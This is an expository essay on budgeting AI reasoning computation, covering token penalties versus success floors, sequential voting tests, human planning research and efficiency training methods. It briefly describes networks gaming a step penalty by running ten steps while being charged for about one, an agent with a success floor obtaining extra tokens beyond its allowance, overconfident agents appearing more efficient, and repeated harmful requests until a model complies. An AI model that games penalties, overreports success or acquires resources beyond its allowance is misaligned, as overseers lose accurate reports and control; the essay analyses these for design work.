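Giving up on the hard tasks maximizes the agent's utility, because using 30,000 tokens would subtract 1.5 and a correct answer adds only 1. The token penalty also leads the agent to think more on the easiest task than it would under the success floor, because tokens there improve accuracy so much that going from 95 to 99.5 percent is still worth the penalty.

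Lowering the penalty per token doesn't fix both problems. A penalty of 0.000005 would get the agent to 95 percent when $s$ is 10,000, but the agent would then use 5,300 tokens when $s$ is 1,000, where 3,000 are enough to reach 95 percent. To reproduce a fixed floor on success, the designer would need a different penalty for every level of difficulty.

The number of tokens that the priced agent uses rises with difficulty until $s$ is about 7,400, then falls. The same hump appears when someone divides a fixed amount of computation among many tasks. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) shows that the way to solve the most tasks with a fixed number of attempts is to give the most attempts to tasks of middling difficulty and none to hopeless ones. Each attempt goes where it adds the most, as if all attempts had the same price. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy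 Optimization* (2026) found this pattern in the best allocation for DeepSeek-V3 on competition mathematics. The allocation can also depend on the size of the budget. In *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024), a system that predicted the difficulty of each question used most of its smallest budget on questions it rated easy or medium, and most of its largest budget on hard ones.

### A floor has no ceiling

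Under a floor on success, a task that is ten times harder takes ten times as many tokens, however hard it already was. A few tasks that are much harder than the rest can therefore make the total very large.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied how success grows when a model makes repeated independent attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the failure rate on each task should fall exponentially. They confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers put to models repeatedly until one complied. But the average failure rate over all the tasks fell much more slowly, because a small share of them had extremely low $q$.

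Those few tasks account for most of the computation needed to meet a floor on success. Reaching a 0.95 chance of success takes about $3/q$ attempts when $q$, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is small. If the values of $q$ are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the average of $3/q$ is infinite, so an agent that has to meet the floor on every such task has infinite expected computation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this is one of the distributions that would produce the slow average improvement.

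Sometimes a model can't reach the required success rate, however long it reasons. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat each response as a race between finishing with the right answer and finishing with a wrong one. They had ten model configurations answer 1,387 competition mathematics questions ten times each, with a cap of 4,096 tokens per response. Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly 74 percent of the time and reached the cap in fewer than 1 percent of its responses. Nearly all its failures were finished wrong answers, so a higher cap could hardly have helped, and it could not have met a required success rate of 95 percent with a single response. Gemma4 31B answered correctly 97 percent of the time, which would meet that requirement.

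The exponential formula assumes that unfinished responses finish at a constant rate, but models that made this assumption fitted the data worse than models that didn't. In some configurations, long responses that were still unfinished became less likely to finish correctly with each further token. On hard tasks, the formula therefore probably understates the computation needed to reach a minimum success rate.

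An agent that can't meet its floor with the computation it has is better off getting more. Suppose that $s$ is 1,000,000 and the agent has an allowance of 1,000,000 tokens, which gives it a 63 percent chance of success. It needs about 3,000,000 tokens to reach its floor of 0.95, so every policy that stays within the allowance falls below the floor, and one that obtains another 2,000,000 tokens meets it. Minimizing computation doesn't discourage this, because the agent compares computation only among policies that meet the floor. An agent with a price of 0.00005 per token would have answered immediately.

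The obvious fix is to cap computation and instruct the agent to stop and report when it can't meet the success floor within the cap. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the agent could meet a 0.95 floor only on tasks where $s$ is below about 3,300. On harder tasks, it would use the least computation by reporting the conflict at the start, and someone else would then decide whether to allow more.

### Wald's test

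Abraham Wald solved one version of this problem in 1945 with the sequential probability ratio test. *ConSol* (2025) uses the test to decide when to stop asking a language model the same question. Medical researchers use such tests to end a clinical trial early once the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and the agent can collect independent votes, such as runs of a model, that are each right 70 percent of the time. Each vote for an answer multiplies that answer's odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. When one answer leads by four votes, its odds are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, which is a 96.7 percent chance of being right. The odds depend only on the lead, so the agent can stop as soon as the lead is large enough to meet the required chance of success.

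If $q$ is the chance that a vote is right and $k$ is the required lead, the chance of choosing the right answer is

$$P_k = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}$$

and the expected number of votes is

$$\frac{k\,(2P_k - 1)}{2q - 1}$$

The denominator is the average gain per vote. With 70 percent accuracy, each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by 0.4 on average, so reaching a lead of four takes a little under ten votes.

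| Required lead | Chance of being right | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 14.8 |

An agent that fixed the number of votes in advance and took the majority would need 19 votes to be right 96.7 percent of the time. Wald's rule uses about half as many because it stops early when the votes agree. No other rule with the same error rates takes fewer votes on average.

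Here too, a penalty per vote and a minimum accuracy can lead an agent to stop at different points. With a penalty of 0.01 per vote, the best lead to stop at is four, the same as with a minimum accuracy of 0.95. If each vote is right only 55 percent of the time, the minimum accuracy requires a lead of 15, which takes about 136 votes. The agent with the penalty stops at a lead of two, after about four votes, and is right 60 percent of the time.

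Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The instructions contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

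The paper sets a floor of 95 percent on the probability of completing the whole puzzle without an error, which allows each move to fail about once in 20 million. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so accepting a move with a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move in a million, which is too many. A lead of three leaves about one in a billion, and the system made every move correctly using that lead. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the task. The paper estimates that a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake.

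Almost all of the computation went into the first three votes on each move, but one move took 18 rounds of voting.

### A floor on every task or on the average

Designers of systems that send each query to a cheaper or more expensive model often set a minimum average accuracy. *UCCI* (2026) minimizes expected cost subject to such a minimum. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes users who would accept a system that matches the best model's output 90 percent of the time at half the cost.

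Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. Ninety take 1 unit of computation each to solve and ten take 50 each, so solving everything takes 590 units. Skipping a task takes no computation, but the task fails. If the agent must succeed on 90 percent of the tasks overall, it minimizes computation by solving the 90 easy tasks, which takes 90 units, and skipping the hard ones. If it must have a 90 percent chance of success on each task, it has to work on the hard tasks too, and it minimizes computation by skipping each task with probability 0.1, which takes 531 units on average. Both policies have the same average success rate, but the first uses about a sixth as much computation and puts all the failures on the hard tasks.

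The pattern is milder when success rises gradually with computation. For two equally common tasks with $s$ of 1,000 and 10,000 and a required average success rate of 0.95, the policy that uses the fewest tokens makes the failure rate proportional to $s$. It succeeds 99.1 percent of the time on the easy task and 90.9 percent on the hard one, and uses about 28,700 tokens for the pair. Requiring 0.95 on each task would take about 33,000.

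The failure rates come out this way because meeting an average success floor with the least computation requires applying the same penalty per token on every task. The designer's choice of floor determines the penalty. *LEASH* (Li, Ma et al., 2025) uses the same connection in reverse. It trains a model to be as accurate as possible under an average length limit, raising the penalty when responses run too long and lowering it when they are short enough. An average floor therefore has the same weakness as a per-token penalty, in that the agent cuts computation on the tasks where success requires the most of it.

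Jiang and his coauthors tested a floor on average accuracy by choosing a model and a token cap for each question. They allowed the share of correct answers to fall at most one percentage point below that of the strongest model, and limited the increases in wrong and unfinished answers. Their best method cut the average cost by 53 percent, with 96.4 percent of answers correct instead of 97.3. The prices were hypothetical, and the savings were smaller when every model had the same base price. Three of the four methods that took account of the question's content slightly exceeded their limit on unfinished answers when moved from the validation questions to new ones, so a floor met on past tasks may also fail on new ones.

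Average accuracy can also hide where existing systems fail. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares systems that choose a model for each query with an ideal system that always picks a model able to answer it, if there is one. Hard queries were a minority of every benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the gap between the existing systems and the ideal one. Requiring a minimum chance of success on each task would prevent this, but only if someone can tell how likely the agent is to succeed on each one.

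### Who estimates success?

The formula takes $P(\pi)$ as given, but estimating it also takes computation. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) shows that computing the success probability exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. The paper's method instead calculates an interval for each available action and stops once the intervals show which action is best. This is easier than finding out whether that action meets a floor on success probability.

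An agent could instead test a policy by running it. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the policy succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, it would need 59 successes in a row. At 3,000 tokens per run, the test would use 177,000 tokens to approve a policy that uses 3,000. Tracking the chance of success during a single piece of reasoning takes even more computation. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) does this by restarting the model many times from every token, so the computation grows with the square of the length of the reasoning. Ten restarts from each of 1,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens.

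Some ways of estimating success take less computation. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a small predictor, called a probe, on a model's internal activity before it begins to answer. The probe estimates how likely the model is to succeed, and the system sends the question to a stronger model if the estimate is too low. In one test, the system matched the stronger model's 91.2 percent accuracy at 17 percent lower cost.

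But an estimate that is roughly right on average can be badly wrong about what more computation will achieve. Jiang and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed by putting their single-attempt predictions into the formula for independent attempts. At 512 tokens per attempt, the formula gave 90 percent, but the true figure was 51 percent. The prediction was too high partly because questions that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty. If the model always solves one question and never solves another, its average success rate is 50 percent, and the formula predicts that ten attempts at either question will almost always include a success. In fact, ten attempts still solve only the first question. Correcting for this variation and for errors in the predictions lowered the prediction to 52 percent.

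If the agent estimates $s$ itself, overconfidence reduces the computation it uses. Suppose it believes that $s$ is 500 when it is really 1,000. It reasons for 1,500 tokens instead of 3,000, concludes that it has met the 0.95 floor, and succeeds 78 percent of the time. An agent that overestimates $s$ by the same factor uses 6,000 tokens and succeeds 99.75 percent of the time. If the designer compares the two by computation and accepts each agent's estimate of its own success, the overconfident agent looks four times as efficient.

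The same happens with Wald's test. An agent that believes its votes are 90 percent accurate, when they are really 70 percent accurate, stops at a lead of two. It expects to be right 98.8 percent of the time but is right only 84.5 percent of the time. It uses 3.4 votes on average, instead of the 9.3 it would use if it knew their true accuracy. If the votes are right only 40 percent of the time and the agent still assumes 70, it stops at a lead of four, believing it is 96.7 percent likely to be right, but it is right only 16 percent of the time.

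Better statistics can't help when a model's most common answer is wrong. *CITE* (2026) describes a stopping rule that limits the chance of wrongly certifying an answer as the most common one, however often the agent checks the count and whenever it decides to stop. But if the most common answer is wrong, more votes only confirm it. Errors can also be correlated across votes. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, if errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. Before filtering, this happened much more often. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the number by discarding unusually long or badly formatted responses, which tended to come from confused reasoning.

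An outside check helps much more. If the agent can recognize a correct answer, it can stop as soon as it finds one. With $s$ at 1,000 and a limit of 3,000 tokens, it still succeeds 95 percent of the time but uses about 950 tokens on average. Checking also reduces the number of samples needed when the right answer is only slightly more common than its nearest rival. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites results that the number of samples depends quadratically on the gap in frequency between the two answers for voting, and linearly for methods that use a verifier. The check has to be reliable and use little computation, and the agent must not be able to skip it. If checking counts toward the computation being minimized, the agent has a reason to check less.

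### Measuring the excess

Yin and Feng built a test in which they could know both whether the agent succeeded and how little computation would have been enough. One of their examples is a web page with two email icons and an instruction to replace the second with the first. An agent may read the whole project before making this two-line change. To measure the waste, they compare the agent's cost $C_{act}$ with the cost $C_{min}$ of the cheapest sufficient course of action:

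$$\mathrm{ACRR} = \frac{C_{act} - C_{min}}{C_{min}}$$

The Agent Cognitive Redundancy Ratio measures how far an agent's cost exceeds the minimum, where cost is a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read. A value of 0 means no waste, and a value of 4 means that the agent used five times the minimum.

Knowing the minimum requires an oracle, a procedure that already has the best solution. Yin and Feng therefore wrote 121 code-editing tasks for a simulated environment, with a best solution for each. The agents are fixed programs, not language models, and any of them can make an edit once it has seen the relevant code. Yin and Feng's method, E3, estimates how much of the project the task involves, tries the smallest edit it expects to be sufficient, and looks further only if a check fails.

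| Policy | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average ACRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Fixed search-and-edit loop | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29 |
| Adaptive retrieval | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| E3 without looking further | 85.1% | 14.9 | 0.47 |
| Oracle | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |

The policy that reads everything wasted the most on the simplest tasks, with an ACRR of 22.1 on edits to a single file and 5.4 on edits that affected the whole project. Yin and Feng acknowledge that this pattern is partly a result of how the ratio is calculated, because a policy with a nearly constant cost has the highest ratio where the minimum cost is smallest. E3 had a 45 percent lower cost than adaptive retrieval on the simplest tasks but did worse on the hardest, where its first attempt was often too small.

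The agent in the fifth row acts on its own estimate and cannot recover after a failed check. It cost 20 percent less than the full method but failed all 18 tasks whose wording made them look simpler than they were. Its ACRR still improved, from 0.55 to 0.47, because Yin and Feng calculate the ratio only for successful runs. The ratio is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate. With the check in place, bad estimates did little damage. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions so that the estimator's accuracy fell from 85 to 67 percent, the full method still solved every task, at 8.7 percent higher cost.

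The savings were much smaller with a real language model. Yin and Feng gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, five edits to make in an open-source code library, with three runs for each edit under each of three sets of instructions. GPT-4o used 18 percent fewer tokens with the E3 instructions than with instructions to be thorough, and 4 percent fewer than with a plain search-and-edit loop. It succeeded in 93 percent of runs with E3, 80 percent with the thorough instructions and 100 percent with the plain loop. Two of the failures came from the provider's usage limit. With so few runs, the 4 percent difference could easily be chance.

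Even the runs that used the least computation were far above the minimum. On one of the simplest edits, the agent following the E3 instructions used about 4,100 tokens, while the files it needed contained about 210. The comparison is harsh because the agent's total includes its instructions and every exchange with its tools. The oracle is also given the right file in advance, so its minimum excludes the computation needed to find it, and an agent that has to search for the file can't reduce its ACRR to zero.

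## What do people do when thinking is costly?

An agent that minimizes computation should plan no further than its task requires, and people often come close to this. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people problems that required planning through one to eight subgoals. Participants tended to start with the shallowest plan that would be enough, instead of planning equally far ahead on every problem.

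Psychologists explain such behavior with the theory that Russell and Wefald developed for computers. People have limited time and one brain, so they too must decide which thoughts are worth having.

### Rules of thumb as good use of a limited mind

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version of the theory resource-rational analysis. It assumes that people make the best use of limited mental resources. A researcher specifies the problem, the available mental operations and the cost of each, then looks for the strategy that does best on average after subtracting the cost of thinking. If people behave differently, the researcher looks for a limit that the model left out. This approach is close to bounded optimality, but applied to people instead of machines.

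On this view, a heuristic, or rule of thumb, can be the best strategy even though it often misses the best answer. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves from any starting position, but the solutions fill a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Nobody could memorize the table, so the longer solutions are better for people.

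Edward Vul and colleagues extended this reasoning in 2014, arguing that it can be optimal to decide on very few samples. A sample is one imagined outcome, drawn in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. Someone who believes that the left-hand option is right with probability $p$ imagines it being right a fraction $p$ of the time. If she acts on one sample, she is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If she worked out $p$ exactly and chose the likelier option, she would be right with probability equal to the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Averaged over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, one sample gives the right answer 67 percent of the time, and exact calculation only 75 percent.

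Suppose each sample takes one second and acting on the decision takes either 10 or 100 seconds. A person who takes more than one sample follows the majority of the samples.

| Samples | Right | Right decisions per hour, 10 seconds to act | Right decisions per hour, 100 seconds to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 218 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 70% | 194 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 71% | 171 | 24.5 |

Deciding from one sample, meaning one imagined outcome, produces the most correct decisions per hour unless acting takes more than 39 times as long as sampling. This argument assumes that the person has many decisions to make and can tolerate mistakes. It does not help an agent that must succeed 95 percent of the time on each task. Even unlimited samples would leave that agent at 75 percent, because the samples come from its own beliefs and add no evidence about the world.

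### Three seconds to look ahead

Testing such theories is difficult because nobody can see which possibilities a person considers. In early studies of planning, participants narrated their thoughts, but these reports were too imprecise to compare closely with a model. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced a task that lets researchers observe the steps of planning. Callaway and colleagues then used such a task in four experiments.

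In the main version, a participant moves a cartoon spider through a web of grey circles, choosing a route of three moves. Each circle hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, all equally likely. Clicking a circle reveals its value but takes three seconds, and the participant can stop clicking and move at any time. There are only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion sequences of clicks, so the clicks reveal far more about someone's planning than the route does.

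The researchers calculated the click sequence that best balances points against a fixed cost per click, and estimated that cost for each participant. They also built 48 heuristic models by combining three search orders with four rules for cutting the search short. Breadth-first search examines all the nearest circles before going further, depth-first search follows one route to its end, and best-first search continues along whichever route looks best so far.

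In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. They scored 0.92 points per round less than the best possible planner would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than someone clicking at random. About 82 percent of their clicks were on a route that was currently the most promising, compared with 52 percent for random clicking. The optimal model also favored promising routes, most strongly when clicks cost the most. It was the best predictor of behavior for 45 participants, while a best-first model was best for 41 and some other model for nine.

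People were less efficient at deciding when to stop. The optimal planner stops mainly when its best route is well ahead of the next best. This gap also influenced participants, but much less. Russell and Wefald's one-step rule earned fewer points than people did and predicted their clicks poorly.

The later experiments changed the task to find out whether people would change their strategy.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Change to the task | What people did |
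|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 298 | Large gains and losses at the start of each route, at the end, or anywhere | Searched breadth-first, depth-first or best-first, as the optimal model did |
| 3 | 291 | Any circle open to clicking at any time | Looked at the ends of routes first when the largest values were there, but otherwise favored working forward |
| 4 | 93 | A road trip with hidden hotel prices | Planned mostly forward, with exceptions when looking elsewhere was more useful |

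The second experiment shows that people don't always use the same heuristic. In one group, the last circle of each route held either +20 or −40, and the earlier circles held only +1 or −1. These participants clicked through small losses to reach the end of a route, as the optimal model did. Across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted behavior better than combinations of the heuristics in seven of the eight environments.

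These experiments gave people unusually good conditions for planning. They practiced repeatedly, saw their score immediately and did not have to remember what they had found, because revealed values stayed on the screen. The webs were small, and chance played no part in what followed a choice. Planning outside the laboratory is rarely like this, so the results show that people can ration their thinking well, but not how often they do.

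### From planning to habit

People can also think less by reusing an earlier decision. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use the example of the route home from work. In model-based control, a person works out a route from a mental map of the roads. Taking the route that has worked before, out of habit, is called model-free control because it needs no map.

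A simple learning rule shows what habits save and what they lose. After each trip, the person adjusts the stored value $Q$ of a route towards the latest result $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

Suppose the usual route is worth 10, an alternative is worth 5, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. If a bridge closes and makes the usual route worth 0, that route's stored value falls by a tenth on each trip. The person drives to the closed bridge seven times before the alternative looks better. A planner would change one road on the map and switch immediately, but would have to work out a route every day.

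Psychologists use a two-step game to tell habit from planning. In one version, a player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70 percent of the time and to the purple planet otherwise, and ship B does the reverse. On the planet, the player picks an alien, whose chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly during the game. Suppose ship A unexpectedly lands on the purple planet and the player finds treasure there. A player acting on habit chooses ship A again because it led to treasure, while a planner chooses ship B because it is more likely to return to the purple planet.

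Most people do some of both. Researchers describe the mixture with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{plan}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{habit}(a)$$

They estimate $w$ from each player's choices, with 0 meaning pure habit and 1 meaning pure planning.

In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues tested whether planning uses mental resources that other tasks also need. On some rounds of the two-step game, players also had to remember two numbers that differed in value and in printed size. After the round, they reported which side had shown the number with the higher value, or the one printed larger. On these rounds, habit strongly influenced their choices and planning had almost no influence. The players had the same map of the game throughout, so the second task must have made the map harder to use.

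*Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015) used the same game and found in two studies that a second task no longer impaired planning in people who had trained on the game beforehand. The cost of planning in a given problem can therefore fall as a person practices.

People also combine planning and habit within a single decision. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* describes a strategy called "plan until habit", in which a person looks a few steps ahead and uses stored values for everything after that. With less time to decide, people plan fewer steps before relying on habit.

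### What higher stakes do

If people weigh the cost of planning against its benefits, they should plan more when more money is at stake. The original two-step game can't test this properly, because planning doesn't increase players' winnings. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* simulated 1,000 players, ranging from pure habit to pure planning, and found no systematic difference in their winnings. Among 197 real players, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers then designed a new game, in which two different starting points lead to the same pair of planets. A planner can apply what it learned from one starting point to the other, while a habit has to form separately for each. In this game, players who planned more tended to win more, with a correlation of 0.55 among 184 players.

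In 2017 Kool, Gershman and Cushman varied the stakes in both games, announcing before each round whether the rewards would be multiplied by five. Players planned more when the stakes were high in the new game, but not in the original. If they had simply tried harder whenever there was more money at stake, they would have planned more in both games, so they seem to have considered whether planning would earn them more.

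This leaves the question of how the brain knows whether planning is worthwhile without doing another costly calculation, the regress that Ortega and his coauthors identified. Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience how much reward planning and habit each bring in a given task, subtract a cost for planning, and use whichever has the higher value. The choice between planning and habit would then itself be something like a habit. This account fits less well with the finding that players of the original game still did some planning, although it earned them nothing extra.

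Some of the planning behind a habit may also happen before the moment of choice. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a system called Dyna, in which an agent trains its habits on imaginary experiences generated from its model of the world, so that it can act quickly later. Kool and colleagues point to evidence that something similar happens in animals, whose brain cells for location replay earlier sequences of activity during rest and sleep. If so, a quick choice during the day can depend on simulation the night before, and measurements taken only at the moment of choice would miss that simulation.

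### Could a cost of thinking explain anything?

The main criticism of resource-rational analysis is that it can't be proved wrong. Nobody observes the cost of a thought directly, so a researcher can choose whatever cost makes the observed behavior optimal. In the first spider experiment, the optimal planner makes no clicks if each costs more than 3.75 points, and many if each costs 0.05, so almost any average number of clicks matches some cost. A researcher who may also add costs for memory, attention or boredom could make nearly any mistake look like a sensible way to save effort.

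The criticism is right about the total amount of thinking, which is weak evidence on its own. But once the researcher has set the cost, the model also predicts which circle a person clicks next and when that person stops. Callaway and colleagues estimated their models on four fifths of each person's data and tested them on the rest. The optimal model had one main adjustable parameter, the cost per click, while the heuristic models had three to nine. The optimal model also predicted that people who clicked more would stick less closely to the most promising route. This could easily have been false, but the correlation was −0.48, or −0.35 after allowing for a pattern that random clicking would also produce.

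Choices that involve no planning model also provide evidence of a mental cost. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) reports six experiments in which people chose freely between courses of action that differed in how much mental control they required. People developed a strong preference for the less demanding ones. Later studies found that payment could overcome this preference, as one would expect if effort were a cost.

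The reply is weaker where the model had to be changed to fit the data. In the third spider experiment, when large values were equally likely anywhere, 92 percent of people's clicks were on a circle whose predecessor they had already revealed, against 76 percent for the optimal model. Callaway and his coauthors suggest that planning out of order is costly for people. They added a preference for working forward, which improved the model's predictions considerably. Without it, breadth-first search predicted the road-trip choices better than the optimal model did. Critics worry about this kind of adjustment, although it has some independent support, since people broke the forward order more often when doing so was more useful. The general claim that people are rational given their limits can fail such tests only if someone says in advance what the limits are, as particular models with stated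 costs do.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Griffiths argues that three limits shape human intelligence: people have little time, a fixed amount of computation and no way to copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Machines need not share these limits, because their owners can add processors, train them on many lifetimes of data and copy what they have learned. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* finds that people choose subgoals that make planning easier, but a machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. Griffiths suggests that machines should resemble people more where they face the same constraints. Penalizing a machine for computation deliberately imposes such a constraint, so the human results are a reasonable guide to the strategies it would favor: stopping when one option is well ahead, searching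 where the large gains and losses are, and reusing old answers.

Planning takes attention that a person could use for something else, such as remembering numbers in Otto's experiment. For an artificial agent, the designer sets the cost of computation. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) subtract 0.1 from a model's training reward for each token of reasoning. They chose 0.1 to put costs and benefits on a similar scale, without accounting for what else the computer could have been doing.

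People also think harder when a decision matters more, provided that thinking helps. An agent with a price per token would do the same if the designer increased the value of success. In the earlier example, with a difficulty of 1,000 and a price of 0.00005, multiplying the value of success by five raises the agent's reasoning from about 3,000 tokens to 4,600 and its success rate from 95 to 99 percent. An agent with a success floor of 0.95 would still stop at about 3,000 tokens, however much the task mattered, unless the designer raised the floor.

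The three-second delay in the spider game is the nearest human equivalent of a penalty that a designer puts on an agent's computation. The experimenters imposed it only on clicks, so participants could add up the revealed values and compare routes in their heads without any added delay. Mental work couldn't replace clicking, which was the only way to learn what a circle held before moving. An artificial agent that already has a model of its surroundings may be able to work out the same information through computation that the designer doesn't penalize.

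## How are AI models trained to pay for reasoning?

The experimenters in the spider game made players wait three seconds for each click. Developers of AI models instead use a penalty during training, which adjusts a neural network little by little to improve a score. They subtract the penalty from the score for each step of computation or each token, so the network learns to skip computation that improves its answers by less than the penalty.

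### Networks that learn when to stop

An ordinary neural network does the same amount of computation on an easy input as on a hard one of the same size. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a network that can repeat its computation a different number of times for each input. After each step, an extra unit in the network produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves to the next input once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps.

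Without a charge, such a network computes for as long as it can, because extra steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore trained it to minimize

$$L + \lambda P$$

where $L$ measures the network's errors, $P$ is roughly the number of steps it takes, and $\lambda$ is the price per step. On one test, networks had to tell whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Without extra steps they were wrong almost 40 percent of the time, and guessing would be wrong half the time. With extra steps and a price of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5 percent. The results depended heavily on the price, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose it unless time and errors shared a unit, such as money.

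Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, treating each number from the extra unit as a probability of stopping. The networks learned to keep this penalty low while running many steps. For example, a network could set its probability of stopping to 0.98 at the first step, 0 at the next eight, and 1 at the tenth. The expected number of steps is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10, or 1.18, so the network is penalized for about one step but runs ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the networks made their last outputs so large that these still determined the answer. Graves penalized the total number of steps instead.

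Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, argue that using as few steps as possible is not necessarily a good objective. Their network minimizes

$$\sum_n p_n L_n + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,G)$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the network stops at step $n$ and $L_n$ is its error if it does. The second term measures how far these probabilities are from $G$, a distribution with the same chance of stopping at every step. The designer chooses $G$ by choosing its average, such as ten steps. This term is not a price, because the network loses by stopping much earlier than $G$ as well as by stopping much later.

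On the same odd-or-even task, a network trained with a $G$ that averaged ten steps settled on about three. Banino and colleagues then trained networks on lists with at most 48 nonzero numbers and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and used about five steps, while Graves's method did no better than guessing. Penalizing steps may therefore teach a network how many steps were enough in training without teaching it to take more on harder problems.

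### Charging for a change of plan

Another early penalty for computation applied to agents that act through options, which are routines lasting several steps, such as walking to a door. A high-level controller chooses the option, and the option-critic method learns both the options and the controller. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the controller may learn to switch options at almost every step, because optimal behavior doesn't require lasting routines.

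*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) therefore introduced a deliberation cost, which the agent pays whenever it switches to a new option. The agent's reward becomes

$$r - \eta\,c$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $c$ is the cost of switching and $\eta$ sets its weight. If a new option would gain the agent 0.05 and switching costs 0.1, the agent keeps its current one. This can speed up learning, but the agent may end up doing worse on the task. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with a cost that the agent learns for each situation and option.

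A deliberation cost discourages the agent from reconsidering by penalizing each switch, regardless of how much computation preceded it. An agent that computed extensively before a single switch would incur the same penalty as one that switched once at random.

### Prices for written reasoning

To train a language model to reason, developers usually sample several answers to each problem, score them, and reinforce the ones that score above the average for that problem. The simplest score is $c$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Efficient-reasoning methods make the score also depend on $n$, the number of tokens.

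All of these methods train a model to maximize a reward that penalizes or limits computation. Nobody has shown that the resulting models are goal-bounded. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, but raising the chance of being correct from 95 to 96 percent still increases the expected reward if the penalty for the extra tokens is small enough. The methods set no probability of success above which further improvement stops counting. These models are therefore evidence about the effects of penalizing computation, not about an agent that minimizes computation once it is successful enough.

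Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three widely used methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every training answer after $B$ tokens and rewards what remains:

$$r = c(\text{first } B \text{ tokens})$$

This is a hard cap, so the model has no reason to shorten answers that already fit.

A method called L1 puts a target length $b$ in the prompt, chosen at random for each training problem, and rewards

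$$r = c - \lambda\,|b - n|$$

L1 trains a model to use the amount of reasoning requested, rather than as little as possible. The model loses reward for missing the target in either direction, so it gets more reward if it pads an answer that is shorter than the target.

The developers of the Kimi language models compare each answer with the others to the same problem. A correct answer earns

$$r = 1 + \beta\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n - n_{min}}{n_{max} - n_{min}}\right)$$

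where $n_{min}$ and $n_{max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest answers in the group and $\beta$ sets the weight of length. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short but still pays for being long. The price per token depends on how much the lengths vary. If they range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, each extra token costs $\beta/2{,}000$, and if they range from 1,000 to 1,020, it costs $\beta/20$. The shortest correct answer always earns the largest bonus, however short all the answers have become, so the pressure to shorten them never ends.

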